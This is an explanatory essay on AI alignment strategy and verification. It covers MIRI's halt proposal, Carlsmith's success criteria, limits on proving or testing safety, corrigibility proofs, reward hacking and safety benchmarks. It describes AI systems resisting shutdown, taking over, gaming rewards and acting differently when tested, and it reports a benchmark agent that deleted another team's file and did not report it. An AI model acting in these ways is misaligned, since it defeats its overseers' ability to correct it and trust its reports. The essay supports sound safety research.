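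Unlike intent alignment, the definition of solving doesn't depend on the AI's motives. A superintelligence with unpleasant aims would qualify if people had arranged its options so that it worked well and never went rogue. More troublingly, the definition of victory doesn't specify who must benefit. Carlsmith acknowledges that a totalitarian regime with safe access to superintelligence would satisfy Benefits even if it used the AI mostly for bad ends. If that regime could never fall, the outcome would count as both victory and an existential catastrophe.

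Carlsmith does not claim that victory is enough for a good future. He cares most about what he calls transition benefits, meaning safe, superintelligent help in handling the arrival of advanced AI. Such help might include making the next systems safe, dealing with reckless developers and thinking through hard ethical questions. He pictures people still trying to understand their situation and still making the important choices, with honest and capable AIs assisting them.

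### The standards he sets aside

Carlsmith's definition of a solved problem is much weaker than the usual expectation that the problem will stay solved. He discusses five stricter standards but does not require them.

*Safety at all scales* would mean being able to progress safely from the first superintelligence to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build. Carlsmith doesn't think people should try to foresee all the difficulties now, because a modest superintelligence that was trying to help would be better at foreseeing them. If it reported that it could find no safe way to continue, human researchers would be unlikely to have found one either.

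*Fully competitive safety* also requires that a careful developer be able to keep pace with even an extremely reckless one. The "alignment tax", the extra time and money that safety takes, would have to fall almost to zero. Carlsmith asks only that the tax be low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a loss of control. He points out that most developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control, so better information and shared safety techniques might make reckless developers more careful.

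*Permanent safety* would secure the world against loss of control forever, which Carlsmith regards as an attempt to control the future too tightly. *Near-term safety* would cover only the first few decades or so after superintelligence. His definition of solving alignment requires neither, so a company could solve the problem and humanity could still lose control of AI days later, because a rogue AI was already loose or a reckless rival had more power. Carlsmith wants to concentrate on the technical question, and he finds some methods of stabilising the world, such as heavy control from the top, frightening. That is a reasonable way to limit a research project, but if a company announced that it had "solved alignment" in this sense, most people would be far more reassured than they should be.

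*Complete alignment* would require a superintelligence that fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. The older argument for this standard is roughly that a superintelligence with long-term goals will pursue them to the extreme, unrestrained by outside limits or its own scruples, and will refuse correction. On this view, unless its goals are exactly right, its extreme pursuit of them will leave a future with almost nothing of value.

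Carlsmith takes none of these steps for granted. He thinks that limiting an AI's options and giving it rules such as "don't lie" can both help, and that people should keep the ability to correct an AI or shut it down. He also doubts that human values are so fragile that a slight error in the starting point ruins everything. Even so, his own standard is demanding, because some superintelligences would have to choose to help people keep later systems safe and correctable.

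### Three factors that decide the outcome

In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith separates the difficulty of the problem from people's ability to cope with it. The difficulty depends on technical facts that nobody chooses, such as which kinds of training lead to scheming. He calls one possible set of these facts a problem profile. The chance of avoiding failure is then a sum over all the profiles the world might face:

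P(no failure) = Σᵢ P(profile i) × P(no failure | profile i)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that people would avoid failure 95 percent of the time if it is easy and 10 percent of the time if it is hard. Their overall chance of avoiding failure is then 52.5 percent. Perfecting the response to the easy case would add 2.5 points, while raising 10 percent to 30 in the hard case would add 10. Carlsmith wants people to make whichever improvements add most for the effort and resources they take, and he warns against demanding safety under every conceivable version of the problem. Requiring a plan to work even if anyone could turn an old iPhone into a hostile superintelligence, for example, might justify a very coercive world government.

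He names three factors that improve the odds, and explains them with a simple model. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. *Safety progress* extends the range. *Risk evaluation* estimates where the range ends and how far the next step in development would move the frontier. *Capability restraint* stops the frontier from moving too far.

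Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak torch to spot it (risk evaluation), and they need the patience to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). A better lamp is little use if they can't see where to point it. Several parties are in the cave at once, each afraid that another will reach the treasure first, so one party's patience does not make everybody safe.

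The model puts many different abilities on a single scale and treats "safe" as yes-or-no, as Carlsmith recognises. It is still useful for comparing plans, because anyone proposing a plan that relies on one factor has to explain why the others can be weak. He also lists "waystations", intermediate goals that would make the rest of the route easier, including a global pause, enhanced human thinking and AI that can help with alignment research. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay adds the idea of an "endgame", in which AI no longer poses any real existential risk, or at least won't until people have had time to plan their future carefully. The same outcome may be an endgame in one strategy and a waystation in another.

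### MIRI's case for stopping first

MIRI relies almost entirely on capability restraint because it has very little confidence in the other two factors.

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and will probably pass it quickly.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would want to disempower or kill humanity, and would be able to.
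5. The world therefore has to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to align it.

For the first step, MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, which in three days became better than any human at the board game Go without studying human games. Computer hardware is also much faster than the brain, and AI that improves AI could speed up progress further.

The second step doesn't assume that an AI has feelings or desires. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans when an opponent obstructs them but keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that long tasks in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, and that an AI with this persistence will treat a person's attempt to shut it down or change its goal as another obstacle. Stockfish does nothing to stop its owner from closing the laptop, because it deals only with moves on the board. MIRI would say that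 a superintelligence doing useful work in the real world has no such limit. That is plausible, but the Stockfish example shows only persistence toward a goal, not resistance to shutdown.

For the third step, MIRI, like Christiano, compares training to evolution, using the example of people's taste for sugar and fat, which guided them to good food until people invented junk food. MIRI argues that developers could not correct a similar error in a superintelligence by trying again, as they normally might, because a situation in which an AI could take over is unlike any test in which it could not. Nobody can safely create that situation to see what happens. The argument is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on any particular training method, but its strength does depend on how sudden the change is. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that if AIs of roughly human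 ability exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a crucially different world that already contains the earlier AIs.

In the fourth step, a superintelligence has reason to remove humans because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and humans use resources and could build a rival AI. It doesn't need to hate them, just as people who clear a construction site don't hate the crabgrass. Some optimists reply that, by the economic principle of comparative advantage, even a strictly superior party can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people did not go on trading with horses after they invented the car. The step also assumes that somewhat wrong goals lead to entirely bad results. This is close to the assumption about fragile values that Carlsmith refuses to take for granted, and it accounts for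 much of the disagreement between him and MIRI.

MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on superintelligence, with tight control over the means of producing it. It believes everyone would die no matter who built the system. As a first step, it asks governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, moving advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and deciding in advance who can order a shutdown. Its website says the only reasonable response is to "stop AI development altogether" until the alignment problem is solved. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian parliamentarians that building the switch would not mean shutting down all AI. It would let governments restrict very powerful general systems if they decided to.

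In Carlsmith's terms, a lasting halt would be a costly non-failure. MIRI would count it as success for now, and would want development to resume only after a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built without destroying humanity. It thinks the research needed to get there could easily take several generations.

### Aligned parts, harmful wholes

Großmann objects that such a halt might never end. He thinks MIRI treats alignment as a problem people can solve permanently, after which development safely resumes. The forum essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes a similar complaint, comparing alignment to a marriage or an economy, which people have to keep maintaining. One commenter replies that an automated system good at managing and negotiating such things could count as the solution. This is a fair point, but somebody would still have to check that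 the system was managing them well.

Großmann's third argument is that alignment "does not compose". Even if every individual system is aligned, the group need not be, and an aligned group need not be good for the society around it. One of his examples is predictive policing. A program sends more officers to a district, the officers record more crime because there are more of them, and the program uses those records to send still more. Each decision may look reasonable, but Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this loop can escalate unchecked even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

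A large volume of submissions can also do damage. People could always send a public agency hundreds of comments or applications, but few did because it took so much effort. If AI removes almost all of that effort, individually harmless submissions can overwhelm an office designed to handle only as many as people would write themselves.

Großmann also cites experiments with groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, using models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues found that a tendency to conform can drive a population of agents towards the opposite of each agent's default opinion. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's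 decisions.

Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows the individual agents to have been perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments therefore support only the weaker claim that present safety training does not reliably carry over to groups. The policing example supports his full claim better, because the fault lies in the loop rather than in any one decision, but the harm is far less severe than extinction. When critics say that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes and not every bad effect, Großmann replies that nobody can identify the catastrophes in advance, since small changes in a complex society may grow and combine. This is a good reason to keep watching for harmful effects, but it doesn't show that any particular loop will end in disaster.

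Großmann wants developers and institutions to monitor AI's effects continually, respond to harm together and hold the people who deploy agents accountable for what the agents do. He offers no final state that would count as success, so a society would be succeeding as long as it kept doing these things well.

### Handing over power gradually

A society might also lose its influence over the future without any accident or revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI-run companies pay the taxes and machines guard the borders, those reasons weaken.

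Each step in handing work and decisions to AI could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that keeps its expensive staff may lose customers to one that replaces them, and a minister who ignores superior AI advice may make worse decisions. People would gradually lose influence over the institutions around them, and states could use AI to shape culture and opinion, making organised resistance harder. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

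The word "only" in their historical claim seems too strong, since many countries support pensioners and severely disabled people who contribute little to production. But pensioners vote and have working relatives, and according to the argument, these forms of influence would weaken too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, notes that both also assume uninterrupted AI progress. A long stall would give people time to notice the trend and respond.

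Carlsmith accepts that a voluntary handover of power to AIs could turn out badly, but he would not count even a bad one as a loss of control. He thinks alignment researchers have too often confused it with the problem of AIs that seize power. The distinction is sensible because the two problems call for different remedies. Making AIs obedient, for example, does not prevent a handover, since a perfectly obedient AI will take over a ministry if the minister asks it to. However, Carlsmith's view implies that people could achieve Safety and Benefits and then drift into a future they can no longer change. That may be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, and for Kulveit and colleagues success would have to include lasting human influence over the economy, the state and culture.

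### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that aligning models is only part of the task, but they are much less fatalistic about institutions. They plot views about AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take the power seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. People who defend existing institutions against AI do the reverse, and the "missing quadrant" is the position of taking both seriously.

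Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An executive may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the sceptic should also ask how to make them faster without making them unsafe. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks.

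Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their example is the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by improving their software, patching it faster and paying people who reported flaws, and access to computers was not restricted. To defend against biological attacks, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and track access to dangerous substances. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

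They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear weapons need hard-to-get enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. A defence that relies on a single chokepoint also fails everywhere if that chokepoint fails. They admit that resilience has a weakness too, because it needs many agencies to plan, spend and cooperate, which the United States government has not been good at.

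The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on technical alignment, but that the foundation now regards alignment as only part of what is needed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues against the views that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

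The history of computer worms supports the case for resilience against human attackers who use AI, which is the threat Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about. It is weaker evidence about a loss of control. The first worms did limited damage, so engineers could learn from them and build better defences, but MIRI fears a first failure that would leave nobody to learn from it. Well-defended power grids and hospitals might slow a rogue AI of modest ability, or at least limit the damage, but nobody has shown that they would stop a superintelligence.

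### Where the positions conflict

If governments agreed on a halt and kept it for thirty years, MIRI would be relieved and would want it to continue until researchers understood alignment. Carlsmith would ask what the halt was leading to, since he sees a pause as a temporary stage and wants the benefits of superintelligence if people can get them safely. Großmann would doubt that a solution would ever come, and would worry that governments had put off other protections while waiting.

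Kapoor and Narayanan would expect the halt to need more and more control over research. Their remark about rivals catching up within months does not quite apply, because the frontier would not be moving under a worldwide halt. But they also warn that a single breakthrough could make powerful models much cheaper to train, and MIRI's monitored sites and tracked hardware would then cover less and less of the danger. How long a halt can last depends heavily on whether training becomes that much cheaper.

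If one careful company had superintelligent agents that did whatever it asked and never went rogue, it would have solved the problem by Carlsmith's definition, even if several rivals were still racing. Carlsmith would hope the company used its agents to make everyone else safer. MIRI would doubt that the company could know its agents were safe, and would point out that a rival's system could still kill everyone. Großmann would want to see what happened when millions of copies began dealing with one another and with people.

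Some measures, such as better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, would be worthwhile in both of these worlds, and none of these positions gives a reason to oppose them. The positions do conflict over the open release of very capable models. A halt like MIRI's would have to prevent such releases above some level of capability, while Kapoor and colleagues plan on the assumption that these models will remain widely available.

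## What can be proved, and how much testing can show

MIRI would lift a halt on superintelligence only once scientists agreed that people could build it safely, and Carlsmith's careful developers need to know where their safety range ends. Both need evidence about a system before it can do harm, and the strongest evidence would be a proof. Großmann argues that there will be no general proof. He thinks that even with a fixed target, nobody can reliably build or certify a system that meets it in open-ended use, though narrow problems under restricted conditions may be solvable.

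### What a guarantee would have to state

People can prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, which is a much stronger reason to trust it than having watched it sort a few thousand. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether alignment could ever be proved in the same way.

A proof that an AI system is safe would have to specify the system, a property and a range of inputs. For a hospital's booking agent, it might show that this version of the agent, with these weights and tools, never takes a patient off the waiting list unless the patient has been treated or a doctor has decided to remove them, whatever messages the agent receives and whatever the database contains. The proof no longer applies if the developer retrains the agent, and a proof that covers only messages in English doesn't guarantee how the agent will handle one in Polish.

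Agarwal argues that, over an open-ended range of inputs, no procedure for checking alignment can be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system) at the same time. Any two of these are possible together. For example, a procedure that calls every system aligned is complete and tractable.

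### Why no general checker exists

One obstacle to proof is computing time. In a common kind of feed-forward network, where information passes through the layers once, each unit acts as a switch that either blocks its input or lets it through. The network is simple to analyse for any one setting of the switches, but the number of possible settings can double with every unit. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Agarwal concludes that checking any non-trivial alignment property, meaning one that some systems have and others lack, is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can check these properties quickly in every case.

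For Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation given enough memory and time, the position is worse. The problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case, however long it runs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved this for the question of whether a program will harm humans. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. It goes as follows:

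1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T halts, so it is harmful exactly when T halts.
4. Asking the harm checker about the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts.
5. Turing showed that nothing can do this for every T and I, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

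The proof doesn't depend on how harm is defined or how clever the AI is. It would work equally well for a checker that looked for programs that print a particular word.

Agarwal's other obstacle is a shortage of evidence. Suppose a tiny model takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above a threshold θ, and the model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries a number in that gap can't tell them apart. Any finite set of tests leaves gaps. A checker that could read the model's single weight, θ, would see the difference immediately. The argument therefore applies only to judging a system by its answers, but nobody yet understands the weights of a large model well enough to check them this way.

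### What the worst case leaves open

These results apply to checkers that must handle every system in a very broad class. Agarwal points out that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so they are not strictly Turing-complete and only the NP-hardness result applies to them. Großmann also acknowledges that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

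In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should build systems that people can check, instead of trying to check arbitrary ones afterwards. A feed-forward network always finishes its calculation, so if its input is L bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs. Whether the network always behaves as required is therefore decidable, but checking this way is hardly practical, since 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, already allow about 10^90 inputs. Melo and colleagues also suggest running every output past a judge program and substituting a harmless default whenever the program rejects one. The combined system then meets the judge program's criteria by construction, but someone still has to write criteria that capture what people want. If developers put the model in a loop, as they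 do to make an agent, the question can become undecidable again because the loop may never end. A counter that forces a stop after a fixed number of steps prevents this.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject this solution for superintelligence. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The size of that input is a serious difficulty, but the language isn't, because people regularly prove things about particular programs written in general-purpose languages. Undecidability rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that approves the programs it can verify and refuses the rest, including many that are safe.

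Agarwal tried a checker of this kind, called interval bound propagation, on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. It tracks the range of values each layer could produce. It certified a safety property over 49 percent of the intended region but could not reach a verdict at 64 percent or more. This mostly shows how loose the method is, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theory. The 32 units can divide the two-dimensional input region into at most 529 pieces, which a slower and more exact method could check one by one. The main obstacles are that no exact method comes close to handling a model with billions of weights, and that nobody has written down "does not cause a catastrophe" as a property such a method could check.

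### Proofs that an AI will accept correction

Corrigibility is a more modest property that might be easier to guarantee. A corrigible system lets people correct, modify or shut it down. Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria in 2015: the system shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that obey the same rules, and otherwise does its assigned task. An agent that simply maximises a reward tends to fail the first two, because it usually gets more reward by staying on.

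Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh disobedience. If the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1, and the task score runs from −10 to 10, an agent that acts without permission loses 86 points, while the most it could gain from the scores for truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and the task combined is 85. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. If the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, the upper bound on its chance of breaking the rules grows in proportion to the error.

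This guarantee holds for an idealised agent, but only under demanding conditions. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, whereas the theorems assume a limit on the largest error in any situation, which finite testing can't establish. The theorem for many-step tasks also requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the highest possible score in one round and γ is the weight the agent gives the next round relative to the current one. One of those margins is at most the fourth weight, and M is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one ninth, which means the agent barely plans ahead.

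Nayebi also proves that being corrigible does not imply being beneficial, or vice versa. An obedient agent helps people only if its overseer is vigilant enough to switch it off when it is about to do damage. If attackers can rewrite the agent, whether the result will ever misbehave is again undecidable. Nayebi proposes instead using statistical queries to check a fixed number of steps, though this check could miss a sufficiently rare violation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a second construction, which converts any goal into a version that accepts updates. It meets all the 2015 criteria except the one about successors, which an extension addresses.

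Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models and is hard to generalise. Perrier proposes using control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep an aircraft steady in gusty wind. Its methods need a mathematical description of how the system responds to each adjustment, and they can give limits that hold with high probability when absolute limits can't be guaranteed. In Perrier's toy example, training adjusts a model's weights with some random noise, and a safety score is a known weighted sum of those weights plus more noise. A controller could then calculate which adjustments keep the score near its target. Nobody knows such a formula for a real language model, and finding one would be most of the work of applying these methods.

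Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. Großmann replies that these guarantees hold only if the world model is accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

### Goodhart's law

Since developers can't prove that a model has the right aim, they train it on a proxy and hope. Goodhart's law, which writers usually attribute to the economist Charles Goodhart, says roughly that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people optimise for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π, a way of behaving, would earn. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

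J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score while making things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning these rooms is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the robot's proxy gives one point for each. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 1 and provides a value of 3. If training leads it to clean the attic and bedroom instead, its score rises to 2 but the value falls to 2.5.

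If the kitchen is worth only 2, any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the proxy is safe unless the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic every day and the bedroom on a random one day in five gets an average score of 1.2 and an average value of 1.3, while one that cleans only the kitchen gets a score of 1 and a value of 2, so the higher score again goes with the lower value. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when a robot can choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot does each thing, so unless the two sets of weights agree, some change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other.

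The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but training may never find it, which is why Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. In an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a more forgiving definition, counting reward hacking only when the optimised policy does worse by the true reward than the policy the developer started from. By that standard some proxies are provably safe, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves this for a proxy corrected with human feedback. The proof guarantees only that the system gets no worse than its starting point, which is reassuring if the starting point was harmless.

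### What a clean test record shows

Without a proof, people have to test. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system's true failure rate were above 3/n, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing n tests without a failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the rule.

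Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore put an upper bound of about 0.03 percent on the failure rate. At that rate, a system that performs a million actions a day could still fail about 300 times a day on average.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

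The true rate might be zero, since that would produce the same record. Whether 300 failures are tolerable depends on what they are. A hospital could accept 300 badly worded appointment letters, but not 300 wrongly cancelled operations.

The second row uses the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 prompts or once in 200, then 520 prompts without a failure should lower their probability for the worse rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two possible rates are once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to 44 percent. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can provide a lot of evidence about common harms and almost none about rare, catastrophic ones.

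Adding more prompts is an inefficient way to gain reassurance. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single failed search then provides as much reassurance as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm. Even a search with a high success rate is uninformative if it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models.

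Dangerous tasks often take several steps, which makes a test record with no successes harder to interpret. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four stages, where the AI failed all ten test attempts at each stage. If every failure sends the AI back to the beginning, it could make 169 attempts in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it could make only 10. Anyone reporting such a test needs to say how much progress the AI loses when an attempt fails.

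### When tests differ from use

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 10,000 prompts are slight variations on 200 questions, and the model treats the variations alike, the tester has only about 200 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5 percent.

A mismatch between tests and use can do more damage. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are of a kind that no tester thought of, and the model fails on half of them. That means 5,000 failures in a million actions, far more than the maximum of 300 suggested by the clean record, and more tests of the same kind would never uncover the problem. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explicitly assume that the AI is no more likely to succeed at any stage in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before, but their audit doesn't check this.

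If a model can tell tests from real use, as Kaur warns some can, even tests that perfectly imitate ordinary requests may not help. The clean record then limits the failure rate only on inputs the model treats as tests, however many trials people run. They need other evidence that the model behaves the same way in real use, such as an understanding of its internal workings. They also can't simply multiply the error rates of different safeguards if those safeguards might fail together.

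Großmann sees the same weakness in monitoring and training. Ball and colleagues have proved that for some models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and training relies on a finite number of examples, so what a model learns may not carry over to new situations. Großmann adds that useful and harmful abilities often overlap, so if an AI can't tell honest users from dishonest ones, advice that fully helps the honest will also help the dishonest. Rare failures also add up over millions of uses, and they may spread if systems copy themselves or if competition favours those that cut corners.

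Großmann is right that no known method gives a general guarantee. But calling alignment unsolvable for that reason holds it to a standard that few technologies meet, and Carlsmith's definition of a solved problem doesn't require a proof. Großmann also accepts that approximate alignment is good enough for many purposes. His argument is strongest where one failure could be irreversible, because even a low failure rate isn't very reassuring there, and nobody can learn the rate by waiting for failures.

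### Should safety research meet a stricter standard?

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research differs from most AI research in two ways. It has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure, while most AI research tries to show that a system can do something. Safety also depends on the worst cases, so the average performance that most AI research reports is not enough. A model that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time may top a leaderboard, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1 percent.

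The arithmetic of testing supports the first reason more strongly for rare harms than for common ones. Kaur calculates that when the rates in question are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean run of 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as one observed failure. Below about 1.3 in 1,000, the observed failure is the stronger evidence.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including registering a study's plan in advance, publishing failures, matching the strength of a claim to its evidence, and commissioning at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. The code would make claims easier to check but would not certify any AI as safe. Navaie recognises that a laboratory may hesitate to adopt it alone, and that some findings are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

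The evidence that researchers fall short of this standard is weak so far. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Applied to zero out of ten, the formula for clean tests gives an upper limit of 26 percent on the share of alignment papers that cite such a check, so independent checks are probably uncommon. But one person did all the coding, and without a comparison group of other AI papers, the pilot can't show that safety research does worse than the rest of the field.

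Navaie also writes that any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure should count as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis has shown otherwise. Taken literally, that would block almost everything, since no amount of testing can show a rate of zero. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, so engineers have to argue from the design and from tests of its parts. Navaie doesn't propose a similar number for AI, which lacks the necessary accident statistics and well-understood ways of failing, but does take from aviation the principle that evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

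That principle is sound, but it applies more naturally to individual claims than to whole fields. A paper reporting that a new training method reduced reward hacking in one set of games needs only ordinary good evidence, and demanding a hostile replication of every such paper would slow useful work. A developer who says that a powerful agent is safe to release to millions of people is making a far bigger claim and should meet the stricter standard, even in a product announcement.

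## Benchmarks and behavioural tests

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring how a model handles them. Developers and outside testers can run the same benchmark on dozens of models, so the scores are easy to compare. Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures, as the 3/n rule shows. A more basic problem is that the score may not measure the quality the benchmark is named after.

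### From a concept to a number

Honesty has no natural unit, so a tester who wants to measure it picks situations in which honest and dishonest models would probably behave differently, such as reporting on a task that went badly. The tester also needs a rule for which reports count as honest and a way to combine the results into one number. That number can leave out much of what honesty means. For example, a model that reports its failures candidly but flatters its users might still get a perfect score.

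The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that the AI security startup launched on 1 December 2026, follows the same steps. The concept it tests is reward hacking on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task in which an agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This counts as cheating because the agent reached the goal in a way that undermined it. Tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary would also count.

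The scoring rule records only whether the agent cheated in each run. Gray Swan repeats every variant of a task five times and averages the results over 25 scenarios. If an agent deleted the file in two of five runs and never cheated anywhere else, its rate would be 40 percent for this scenario and 40/25 = 1.6 percent overall. The overall rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that cheats occasionally everywhere and one that cheats habitually in one kind of task, though Gray Swan also publishes the results for each environment. It also doesn't measure how badly the other team needed the file.

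### What 210 benchmarks measure

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks from the research literature. They defined AI safety broadly, as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so the review includes tests for bias and toxic language as well as tests of whether people can trick a model into giving dangerous help. They coded each benchmark by hand for the kinds of risk it covers, how it quantifies risk, and how it connects those numbers to the world outside the test. They caution that the exact counts only indicate trends.

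| What the benchmarks do | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only known risks that the designers defined in advance | 170 (81%) |
| Rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 (79%) |
| Use isolated single exchanges with a model | 143 (68%) |
| Ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| State explicitly which risks they cover | 72 (34%) |
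| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) |

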